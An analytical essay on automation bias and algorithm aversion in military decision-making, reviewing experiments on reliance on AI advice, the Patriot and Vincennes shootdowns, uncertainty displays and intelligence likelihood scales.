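Automation bias leads to over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice, and algorithm aversion leads to under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice. Either error can cause deaths. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

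Each error has its own rate:

over-reliance = wrong advice accepted / all wrong advice

under-reliance = right advice rejected / all right advice

The figures in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which the AI was right in 75% of trials, show why the denominators matter. Out of every 100 trials, the results were:

| | Accepted | Rejected | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 54.2 | 20.8 | 75 |
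| Wrong advice | 15.3 | 9.7 | 25 |
| All | 69.5 | 30.5 | 100 |

Participants accepted 15.3 of the 25 wrong pieces of advice, or 61%, and rejected 20.8 of the 75 right ones, or 28%. Dividing both counts by all 100 trials would give 15% and 21%, making under-reliance look like the bigger problem. Participants would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all the advice, but their own choices were right at most 64% of the time. A headquarters that recorded only how often its officers overruled the software would see a rate of 30.5% and might mistake it for healthy scepticism.

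Counting both errors also shows whether a safeguard improves people's judgement or only makes them trust the machine less. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports a 400-person trial of a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and answers that only implied their conclusion. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance.

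A good test of trust in AI advice includes a group that works without it, because some people would make the same mistakes unaided. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified patterns of light and dark cells. On one type of pattern, the error rate was 4% without advice and 35% when the system gave the wrong answer, so the advice accounts for about 31 percentage points. Researchers can also ask for a first answer before showing the advice. With AI-written text, they can count the errors that readers miss and the sound passages that readers doubt, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) does.

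### Friend or enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. Participants practised on five pictures with immediate feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify the aircraft in each of ten more pictures, with parts of it hidden. After most answers, they received advice said to come from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and the advice was randomly right or wrong.

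People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on their background in AI, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience. It was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. A well-tested human was the most persuasive adviser, but among advisers still in testing, people preferred the AI.

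The main measure counts changing a wrong answer to a right one the same as changing a right answer to a wrong one, so the fall from 25% to 16% could mean that knowledgeable people ignored good advice. A result in the appendix suggests otherwise, because among people who had done badly during practice, accuracy with an algorithm's advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. However, only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions fully correctly, so the result for the top of the scale is based on few people.

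Most participants also found the task very hard. The average score on the five practice pictures was 2.65, or 53%, when guessing would have scored 50%. It is sensible for someone who is almost guessing to take the advice of a well-tested system, even if it turns out to be wrong. The switching rates are therefore better evidence of whose advice people follow than of whether they follow it too much.

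In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%).

These percentages appear to have the wrong denominator. If 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and 44% of those rounds came with AI advice, there would be about 519 rounds with advice, close to the 516 reported. The 516 therefore seem to include rounds in which the advice was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. About half of the advice was wrong, so the real rates are nearer 8% and 18%. The paper's regression, which uses only rounds with wrong advice, gives 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. Cadets still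 made these errors less than half as often as civilians, but both groups made them about twice as often as the headline figures suggest.

The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to use. The paper reports 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians, and concludes that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. But 44.4% of 516 rounds is 229, which would be nearly nine-tenths of the rounds in which cadets received correct advice. The count probably includes many rounds in which cadets had already answered correctly and had no reason to change their answer. With those rounds included, the figure doesn't measure under-reliance and can't support the comparison with automation bias.

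Training may explain why the cadets did better, but the evidence is indirect. They knew more about AI than the civilians and identified 77% of the aircraft correctly during practice, against the civilians' 52%. Yet neither AI background nor practice score predicted who would follow wrong advice once the analysis controlled for group. Selection, motivation or a habit of checking could also explain the difference. The researchers surveyed the civilians in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey.

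Cadets did respond to information about testing. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was not, while civilians did so in 11.7% and 11.4%. The absolute rates are uncertain because the paper's tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as those in its text. The well-tested adviser in the experiment was wrong as often as the other, so the cadets gained nothing by preferring it, though with real equipment this preference would usually be sensible.

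Participants read a single sentence saying that an algorithm had identified the aircraft as friendly or hostile. They had no fluent explanation to persuade them and no source to check. The study did not involve a chatbot, although Defense One described the cadets' advantage as a lower tendency "to trust a mistaken chatbot".

### Labels on a gunner's screen

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team with a remote weapon. They watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared carrying a rifle, a gun, a phone or a camera. They either clicked the mouse to shoot or let the clip finish, and were allowed to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.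 Some clips showed boxes and labels like those of a real object-recognition product, with some labels right and others wrong. The remaining clips had no boxes or labels.

The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether participants chose correctly. Dobos and colleagues think the trainees trusted their own eyes. They also note that they had told participants the labels could be wrong.

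The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect, one large enough to matter to a weapon designer. In one set of clips, the estimated effect of a correct label on the odds of a right decision was zero, but the margin of error ran from a decrease of about a third to an increase of about half.

The trainees also had room to improve, at least in some clips. If the model is an ordinary logistic one, its published estimates imply that participants in that set chose correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the stranger had a camera and they should have held fire. Dobos and colleagues considered the right decisions obvious. If participants disregarded the labels because they were confident in what they saw, that confidence was often misplaced.

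Another explanation is that the labels identified objects, while the order to fire depended on the stranger's intent. A trainee could believe a label that said "camera" and still think that someone walking towards the team was dangerous. Similarly, Maven correctly recognised a vehicle near Barisha, but this did not show who was inside.

The warning about faulty labels probably isn't the whole explanation either. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants who were warned that the system could be wrong still erred on 32% of the items where its advice was wrong, compared with 35% without the warning. In the two experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants first decided whether they saw a threat. They then heard a robot's opinion, which was random, and their accuracy fell by about 20%.

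### Fifty articles in half an hour

Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, ran the experiment closest to an analyst's desk work. They gave 29 German soldiers, aged 20 to 33, half an hour to answer questions using 50 news articles about the poison gas attack in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Fourteen of them had an AI tool that answered questions in ordinary language with references, summarised articles and marked names and places. The other 15 had a keyword search and saw the opening words of each paragraph instead of a summary. Seven experienced military analysts answered the same questions without AI or a time limit, taking nearly four hours on average, and their answers were the standard for judging the soldiers' answers.

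The soldiers with AI scored 18.2 points on average, and those without it scored 11.5. In a second task, both groups rated how likely various statements were on NATO's five-step scale, which runs from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely". The AI group's ratings differed from the experts' by 0.85 of a step on average, and the other group's by 1.04. The improvement was small and, with so few participants, only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

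The AI helped participants estimate likelihood, but it made no significant difference to their ratings of how much confidence the sources justified. Nitzl and colleagues suggest that both groups may have felt they had missed something because they had too little time.

The time limit probably explains much of the gain. Participants had 25 minutes for the first task, or 30 seconds per article if they tried to read all 50. About a third of the articles were irrelevant but contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", so a keyword search returned them. The AI group did clearly better on questions with short factual answers, such as who controlled the area. The difference was not significant on three of the seven groups of questions, which mostly needed longer, argued answers. Western governments said the Syrian air force had dropped the gas in the attack, while Syria, Russia and Iran said the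 air force's bombs had hit an insurgent gas store. The AI helped people find both accounts, but there is little sign that it helped them weigh one against the other.

The task also included two trick questions to which "none" was a correct answer. One asked which other nations took part in the later US strike on a Syrian airfield, and the other asked what signs there were of a conventional explosion without a release of gas. The AI search got both wrong because it always found a passage that seemed to answer the question. Nitzl and colleagues do not report how many soldiers repeated its answers, which would have measured over-reliance directly. A tool can raise the average score while causing new errors on questions the sources don't answer.

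The soldiers liked the automatic summaries best of the three functions. The tool shortened articles mainly by cutting parts of sentences, because versions in the model's own words had added information from its training. Cutting reduces inventions but could still remove a "possibly", as in the experiments on summaries. The study did not check for such losses. One of its four authors works for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, so a repeat of the experiment by an outside team would be useful.

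### When people accept or resist advice

Wrong AI advice can mislead people even when they see the evidence directly, although the Australian results suggest that seeing it may offer some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms while looking at the images themselves. When a supposed AI system suggested the wrong category, the least experienced radiologists' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the most experienced group's fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The radiologists had to make finer distinctions than telling a rifle from a camera, and the system had been right on the first ten images. An analyst looking at a hazy photograph of a half-hidden vehicle is probably closer to the radiologists' position than to the gunners'.

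The radiologists' results also limit how much one can expect from training. Experience helped, but even the best group got most of those images wrong. The cadets had a lower error rate, but their task had only two possible answers and came with a guide to the features.

It may also matter whether people see the advice before or after making their own judgement. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, on matching faces, cites early evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they make their own judgement first. Everyone in the aircraft experiments did so, whereas an analyst using Maven normally sees the picture with the yellow box already on it. The aircraft experiments could therefore underestimate how often an analyst would follow a wrong label, though the Australian trainees saw labels from the start and did not noticeably follow them.

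Time pressure makes advice more attractive and leaves less time to check it. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers 3 to 4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, although those rounds also hid more of the aircraft. In the German experiment, time pressure may have made the tool more useful, because people would otherwise have left most of the articles unread. Whether time pressure makes reliance harmful therefore depends partly on how good the advice is and what people could have done without it.

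The accuracy of the advice also affects how closely people check it. An earlier review cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* found more automation bias when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. In the aircraft experiments, about half the advice was wrong, and participants were not told which. A detector that is right 95 times in 100 would mislead people less often, but they might be more likely to accept its wrong answers.

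The stakes in these experiments were simulated, but they still seem to affect people. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in July by the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Of the experiments on military personnel described here, this is the largest and the closest to actual targeting software. However, declining a strike may not show distrust of the algorithm, because someone may trust its identification completely and still think a strike that would kill many civilians is wrong. Comparing responses to identical advice from an algorithm and from a human would help to separate distrust of the algorithm from objections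 to the strike.

The result and the Israeli officer's statement that he spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names could both be true, although they seem to conflict. Participants in an experiment are normally free to reject advice, while the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said the army asked them to treat Lavender's output as an order. Even people who distrust an algorithm may follow it if their superiors require it, and an experiment on individual judgement cannot measure that pressure.

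### Crews, summaries and live sensor data

No published study appears to have tested real crews acting on language-model summaries of live sensor data. Among the closest experiments, the aircraft and gunner tests used pictures without written summaries, and the German test used summaries, but only of news articles. Participants made their decisions alone, whereas a situation report passes through several people, each of whom may assume that someone else has checked it.

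These designs also tend to miss a common form of over-reliance, in which people follow a machine without consulting evidence they could easily check. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes this from following a machine despite knowing of evidence against it. The aircraft and gunner experiments showed everyone the picture, so participants did not have to decide whether to open it. An officer who reads "launcher detected" in a brief may never ask for the image. The studies also could not record what happens when the software misses something, because the aircraft participants could not revise an answer without first receiving advice.

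Fatigue is another gap, since crews work at night and for long periods. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, found that tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. Automatic cues did not improve participants' performance when they were alert.

A realistic test would need many reports because serious errors should be rare. If a summarising tool makes a serious mistake in 5% of its reports, researchers could need as many as 96 mistaken reports, and so about 1,900 reports in all, to estimate within about ten percentage points how often crews accept the mistakes. They could plant extra errors to save time, but crews who keep finding mistakes will soon read more carefully than crews in ordinary service. In military exercises, organisers could avoid this problem by planting only one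 or two errors per crew across many crews, then recording who opened the original image before acting.

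## Showing the machine's uncertainty: the Patriot losses of 2003 and display trials

In most of these experiments, people received advice as a bare statement or label, such as "hostile". The crew of a US Army Patriot battery, which has a radar and interceptor missiles for air defence, received similar advice in Kuwait in March 2003. They had about a minute to act on it, and they shot down a British Tornado, killing its pilot and navigator. Researchers have since tested whether people decide better when a display also shows how far they can rely on the machine.

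### A Tornado classified as a missile

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq at 2:48 in the morning and had just begun its descent when Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals and would have threatened the battery. The computer's criteria included the object's flight profile and whether it answered an electronic challenge known as identification friend or foe (IFF). The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not just the ones Iraq was known to have. A descending Tornado that did not answer the IFF challenge met all of them.

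Patriot displays its computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The missing IFF reply was weaker evidence of an enemy missile than it looked, because a friendly aircraft with an IFF fault would not reply either. The inquiry board thought the Tornado's IFF had most likely lost power, a failure that the cockpit might not have shown. The battery also had no codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, so it could send only the encrypted challenge. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a power failure might have disabled Mode 1 as well.

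Friendly aircraft also far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the US defence secretary, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each engagement. If IFF failed on 1% of friendly flights and 1% of those resembled an anti-radiation missile (both rates are invented), the display would show about four false missiles. If the enemy also fired two real ones, only a third of the missile symbols would be right. Neither official summary mentions Iraq firing any anti-radiation missiles.

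The inquiry board found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. It did not accuse this crew of breaking rules. If they had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

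Early in April a Patriot killed a US Navy pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* mentions. The Defense Science Board's summary suggests that the system had classified his fighter as a ballistic missile. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that in a third incident a US pilot bombed the radar of a Patriot battery that was tracking the pilot's aircraft.

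The US panel still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, at least eight interceptions succeeded, and none of the nine missiles did any damage. However, the panel found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that the links between air-defence systems were inadequate. It also thought that largely automatic operation, which suits a heavy missile attack, was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training. Operators would also need different skills to take more control. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years,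 and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied.

A confidence score might not have saved the Tornado. The computer checked whether the track met fixed criteria, so it may not have had a probability to show, and any score computed from the same broad criteria could have been high. A line reading "no encrypted reply, Mode 1 not checked, also fits a descending aircraft" would have been more useful because it would have given the crew a reason to call the neighbouring battery.

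### The Vincennes and its altitude data

Better uncertainty displays would have helped the crew of the Vincennes even less. They shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The official US investigation found that the ship's system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might.

*What is Human in Judgment?* treats the Vincennes case as people rejecting a machine's correct output, but someone who misreads an altitude has not decided to distrust it. The altitude was not in serious doubt, so a confidence score of 99% beside it would have added little. An upward arrow might have helped, as might a habit of reading out two successive altitudes instead of saying "descending". The crew needed a clearer display of a reliable measurement, unlike the Patriot crew, who needed to see that the classification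 was doubtful.

### When a probability should change the decision

A displayed probability is useful only if it can change what somebody does. Suppose a crew can either engage an object or hold fire. Let p be the chance that it is hostile, C1 the cost of engaging something that is not hostile, and C2 the cost of failing to engage something that is. On average, engaging costs (1 − p) × C1 and holding fire costs p × C2. Engaging is better when

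(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2

which rearranges to

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If a wrong engagement does four times as much harm as a miss, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. The table gives the average harm in units of C2.

| Chance that the object is hostile | Cost of engaging | Cost of holding fire | Better choice | Most that a perfect second look is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.40 | 0.15 | Hold fire | 0.15 |
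| 65% | 1.40 | 0.65 | Hold fire | 0.65 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 | Equal | 0.80 |
| 87% | 0.52 | 0.87 | Engage | 0.52 |
| 99% | 0.04 | 0.99 | Engage | 0.04 |

The vehicle under the trees appears here three times. Its raw score of 87% is above the threshold, but its score of 65% after one kind of correction is below it, as is the 15% that follows from the base rate among 1,000 ordinary vehicles. Even when two independent sensors agree on a launcher in that area, the chance that one is there is only about 77%, just below the threshold.

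The last column covers a third option, waiting to look again. A perfect second look would remove the expected loss of the better of the other two choices, so it is worth at most that much. Real ones are worth less because they can be wrong. A second look is worth most near the threshold. At 87% it may still be better than engaging immediately, but at 99% it would be better only if waiting did almost no harm.

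How bad each mistake is depends on the situation. If missing an attacker is nine times as bad as hitting a friend, the threshold falls to 10%. A crew that believes a missile is heading for its own radar may reason this way, and it could be right under a heavy missile attack, when more of the objects on its screen would also be hostile. But a crew can't sensibly weigh these harms in one minute, so commanders would have to set the threshold beforehand and change it as conditions change. Passing the threshold also doesn't make an attack permissible if the law or the rules of engagement forbid it.

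### Telling people how reliable the aid is

Canadian researchers studied a problem much like the Tornado's among soldiers on foot. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises their work on a device that lets a soldier point a rifle at someone and send a laser query. If the person is a friendly soldier, a transponder on their helmet returns a signal. If no signal comes back, the person may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend without a working transponder.

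How a soldier should treat a missing answer depends on how often transponders fail. Suppose half the people a soldier meets are enemies and the rest are friends. If 20% of the friends' transponders fail, someone who does not answer has a 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 83% chance of being an enemy. If 40% fail, the chance is 71%. If the threshold for firing is an 80% chance, the soldier should fire in the first case but not in the second, although the device gives the same feedback in both.

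The researchers recorded how often participants engaged enemies and how often they engaged friends by mistake. They used these rates to calculate sensitivity (how well participants told the groups apart) and response bias (how readily they fired). The best response bias depends on how common enemies are and how serious each type of error is, so the researchers could calculate it and see whether participants relied on the device too much or too little.

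In the first experiment, by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, participants struggled to estimate how reliable the device was. Telling them its true reliability led them to trust and rely on it appropriately. Bryant does not report how large the improvement was. The participants received a correct figure, which a unit in a new theatre may not have.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a more recent trial. Participants were told that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. They answered questions alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with an explanation as well. Seeing the answer improved their accuracy substantially, but only to 49.8%, and the explanation left it at 48.8%, although participants became more confident. If the AI did as well in the trial as before, they could have reached about 76% by copying it. The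 odds of switching from their first answer fell by about 42% for each extra point of confidence in it. The published test statistics imply that there were only about 27 participants.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* shows that people can know an aid's record and still use it poorly. Feedback meant to correct their level of trust may not help either. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), such feedback did not help people use an aid more accurately or add to the benefits of making the aid more transparent.

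### Confidence that changes from case to case

A system's overall record also doesn't show which of its answers to doubt. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display that did. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw its confidence change during the flight.

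The pilots with the changing display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working. This is among the best evidence for showing uncertainty, because it improved how skilled people flew and not only how they rated their trust. But a pilot who chooses the wrong response to icing usually has time to notice and try another, while a missile crew has much less chance to correct a launch. The crew would benefit before launching, if falling confidence persuaded them to wait.

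*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust a model but did not make the joint decisions more accurate. An invented example shows how this can happen. A model makes 100 detections. It gives 70 of them high scores, of which 63 are right, and 30 low scores, of which 18 are right, for a total of 81. An analyst rightly accepts the high-scoring detections and judges only the 30 low-scoring ones herself. If she works from the same hazy pictures and also gets 18 right, the total is still 81. If she had a radar image that let her get 24 right, the total would rise to 87.

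### Bars and dots above a target

Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, tested displays of uncertainty on soldiers deciding whether someone was an enemy. Thirty-six US soldiers took part, and the analysis used data from 29. In virtual reality, a figure walked towards them down a street from 75 or 50 metres away. They had to classify it as friendly or enemy by its camouflage, which was either clearly one side's pattern or a mixture of both, while watching nearby windows for a civilian.

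A box always surrounded the figure. In some blocks of trials, the display showed only the box. In others, it also showed the estimated chance that the figure was an enemy, either as a bar above the box that filled in proportion or as a row of ten dots. The estimate updated ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached.

Gardony and colleagues expected both displays to improve accuracy and the dots to work best, but there was little evidence that either display changed the overall error rate. The error rate depended far more on what the soldiers could see. It was 27% when the camouflage was clear and 48% when the pattern was almost an even mixture. It was also lower for near starts (30%) than for far ones (40%).

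The displays did seem to change the kind of error. The table gives estimates for figures in clear camouflage.

| Starting distance and display | "Enemy" answers that were wrong | "Friendly" answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Near, plain box | 10% | 34% |
| Near, bar | 10% | 27% |
| Near, dots | 5% | 28% |
| Far, plain box | 18% | 38% |
| Far, dots | 33% | 37% |

The table omits the bar at the far distance, because the published estimate lies outside its own margin of error.

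With a plain box, soldiers were more careful about answering "enemy" than "friendly", probably because their training warns against shooting their own side. At the far distance, this caution disappeared with both displays. Gardony and colleagues interpret this as greater trust in the machine when people cannot see well, which is reasonable, but it could also lead to more friendly fire. At that distance, about 67% of "enemy" answers were right with the dots, compared with 82% with the plain box. This difference is uncertain because the margins of error overlap (53% to 80% with the dots, 66% to 94% with the box). If a wrong engagement is four times as bad as a miss, soldiers should answer "enemy" only when the probability is above 80%, so an average of 67% means that they sometimes answered "enemy" when the probability was too low.

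The game may have made this problem worse. Points and the risk of a trial ending early led soldiers to answer in 3.3 seconds on average, compared with 15.7 seconds in an earlier version. The estimate improves as the target approaches, so it is little help to soldiers who answer early. The dot display also rounded estimates to the nearest 10%, so 75% and 84% both appeared as eight dots out of ten, and a soldier following an 80% rule could not have told them apart.

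### Choosing a format

The table applies several formats to the half-hidden vehicle, using its corrected scores.

| Format | Example | What it preserves | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Launcher, 65%" | A figure to compare with a threshold | Looks precise even when nobody has checked it |
| Frequency | "7 out of 10" | The same figure in a form that people can count | Rounding can move it across a threshold |
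| Words | "Probably a launcher" | A rough sense of likelihood that fits in a sentence | Readers attach different numbers to the same word |
| Range | "Between 40% and 85%" | How far the estimate might move | People often misread ranges |
| Colour or fading | A paler box | A quick impression of doubt | Small differences disappear, and a faint threat is easy to miss |
| Ranked alternatives | "Launcher 65%, tanker truck 21%, logging truck 14%" | What else the object could be | Omits anything missing from the list of labels |
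| "Unable to identify" | "Vehicle, type unknown" | The fact that the software cannot decide | Readers may take it as hostile or as harmless |

Research that Gardony and colleagues review favours frequencies over percentages, especially for people less comfortable with numbers. It also suggests caution about ranges, since even experts often misunderstand simple error bars. In a 2012 study of visual cues for uncertainty, people found fuzziness the most intuitive of six cues and transparency the least. But blurring a target box may make the target harder to see.

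A range can be valuable despite these problems because it shows whether waiting could help. Suppose two vehicles each have a 65% chance of being a launcher, and the threshold for firing is 80%. If further evidence could move the first vehicle's probability only to between 60% and 70%, there is little reason to delay the decision to hold fire. If it could move the second's anywhere from 30% to 95%, another look could change the decision.

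The placement of the information also matters. In a later Canadian experiment by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, participants told friends from enemies better when reliability appeared as a graphic that dimmed and broke up as the aid became less reliable. They relied on the aid more appropriately when one element of the display showed both its identification and its reliability. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) compared two ways of showing the probabilities of target identities on a US tactical map, a printed label and a dot that revealed them when the user hovered over it. Users understood the situation best with the label, which they could not overlook. The sample was small, and the study tested only these two designs.

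For a single important vehicle, ranked alternatives are probably the best default. They would have kept "tanker truck" visible in the Scud hunt of 1991, and they help analysts decide what to look for next. The display should show "unable to identify" when no label fits well, preferably with the reason, because people can easily treat missing information, such as a missing IFF reply, as evidence of an enemy. In written reports, fixed scales of likelihood terms can make the wording less ambiguous.

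### Clutter, delay and wrong numbers

Three alternatives and a range beside each of 200 vehicles would make a map unreadable. Clutter can also cause errors by hiding a target or distracting from it. But leaving uncertainty out can distract people too. Gardony and colleagues cite evidence that imperfect target aids narrow people's attention, and that showing the aid's uncertainty reduces this effect. A reasonable compromise would be to show full details for the objects someone is about to act on, and a short label for the rest. The details should open automatically, because the map trial suggests that people miss information they have to ask for.

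Reading a display also takes time, and a crew facing a real missile may have none to spare, which is a good reason to keep such a display to a few words. But delay can also be useful. When the Tornado was lost, a few more seconds would probably have changed its classification. A display could show how long the crew can safely wait so they don't have to guess, and a crew with 40 seconds to decide could then use 20 of them to call the neighbouring battery.

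People can also ignore the display and fire despite a pale box or a score of 65%, as senior officials reportedly ignored the warnings before Minab. A threshold can make the problem worse if people under pressure to find targets lower it, or if they learn that everything above it gets approved without a second look.

The most serious problem is that the confidence score itself can be wrong. In the US Air Force test, the software's confidence was 90%, but it was right only about 25% of the time. A crew with an 80% threshold would have engaged every target the software identified, with an average harm of 0.75 × 4 = 3 per target. Holding fire would have caused an average harm of 0.25, a twelfth as much. Displaying the 90% score would therefore have been worse than displaying no score, if a crew without one would have been more careful. The trials provide little evidence about this danger, because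 the Canadian participants who relied on the aid appropriately had been told its true reliability, and Gardony and colleagues programmed their estimate to improve as the target approached.

A display could therefore show the detector's recent record beside its score, for example "90% confident, right in 12 of the last 50 checks in this area". Checking 50 objects would be hard in war, but even a small record can be informative. With 50 checks, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, so the true rate would very likely be below 40%. A commander using an 80% threshold would not need a more exact figure to hold fire.

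## Cross-checking sources and stating confidence separately

A detector's recent record shows how often it is right about launchers in general, but not what other evidence exists about one vehicle under the trees or whether that evidence is independent of the detector. Intelligence analysts have long worked under rules about such evidence. The main US rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. The directive does not mention AI, but it covers every analytic product those agencies issue, presumably including those that a language model drafts.

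### Seven terms and their ranges

The directive requires analysts who state how likely something is to use one of seven terms or its listed synonym. Britain has a similar scale called the probability yardstick. According to a UK government news story, Defence Intelligence developed it in the early 2000s. The British ranges below come from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

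| US term | Range | UK term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
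| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to under 100% |

The two scales are not interchangeable. If the evidence supports a 40% chance that the vehicle is a launcher, an American analyst should write "unlikely" and a British one "realistic possibility". A commander in a joint headquarters could easily think the analysts disagree, and a language model merging their reports would need a record of which scale each analyst used.

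British analysts use words because most of their judgements do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. A detector does produce a figure, which makes the scale easy to misuse. On the US scale, the half-hidden vehicle's raw score of 0.87 would become "very likely", its corrected score of 65% would become "likely", and the 15% that follows from the base rate among ordinary vehicles would become "very unlikely". A program that converted raw scores into the directive's terms would produce correctly worded reports that could be badly wrong. It would have to start from a probability that already accounts for calibration and the base rate.

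The British guidance also warns against phrases such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which imply a judgement without making it clear. Software could flag "might", "could" and "indicate" in a draft for replacement with a term from the scale. Someone would then have to decide how likely it is that "patrol and local reporting indicate two launchers", and would probably need to read the patrol's report first.

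Human analysts do not always follow these rules. A contributor to The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of assessments says that only a tiny percentage used the Directive 203 framework, and objects that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. But five of the seven ranges are between 10 and 25 points wide, which weakens the objection, and an analyst who writes "likely" is already using one of the directive's terms. If analysts often choose these terms without thinking about their ranges, a model trained on their old reports will learn the same loose usage.

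### Confidence in its own sentence

Directive 203 also bars analysts from stating a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We assess with low confidence that the vehicle is likely a launcher" breaks this rule, and a hurried reader might read "low" and "likely" together as "perhaps". The analyst could instead write, "The vehicle is likely a launcher. Our confidence in this judgement is low because we have only one photograph of it."

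British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex or changeable the subject is. They also explain where the remaining doubt comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. An assessment of the vehicle under the trees would be weak on all three counts if the only image is hazy, nobody has compared it with pictures of tanker trucks, and the vehicle can leave within minutes.

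Stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences is clearer for a reader, but a summarising model can easily drop the second sentence. A safer design would store the likelihood, the confidence level and the reason for that level in separate fields, and the software would print all three together wherever the judgement appeared.

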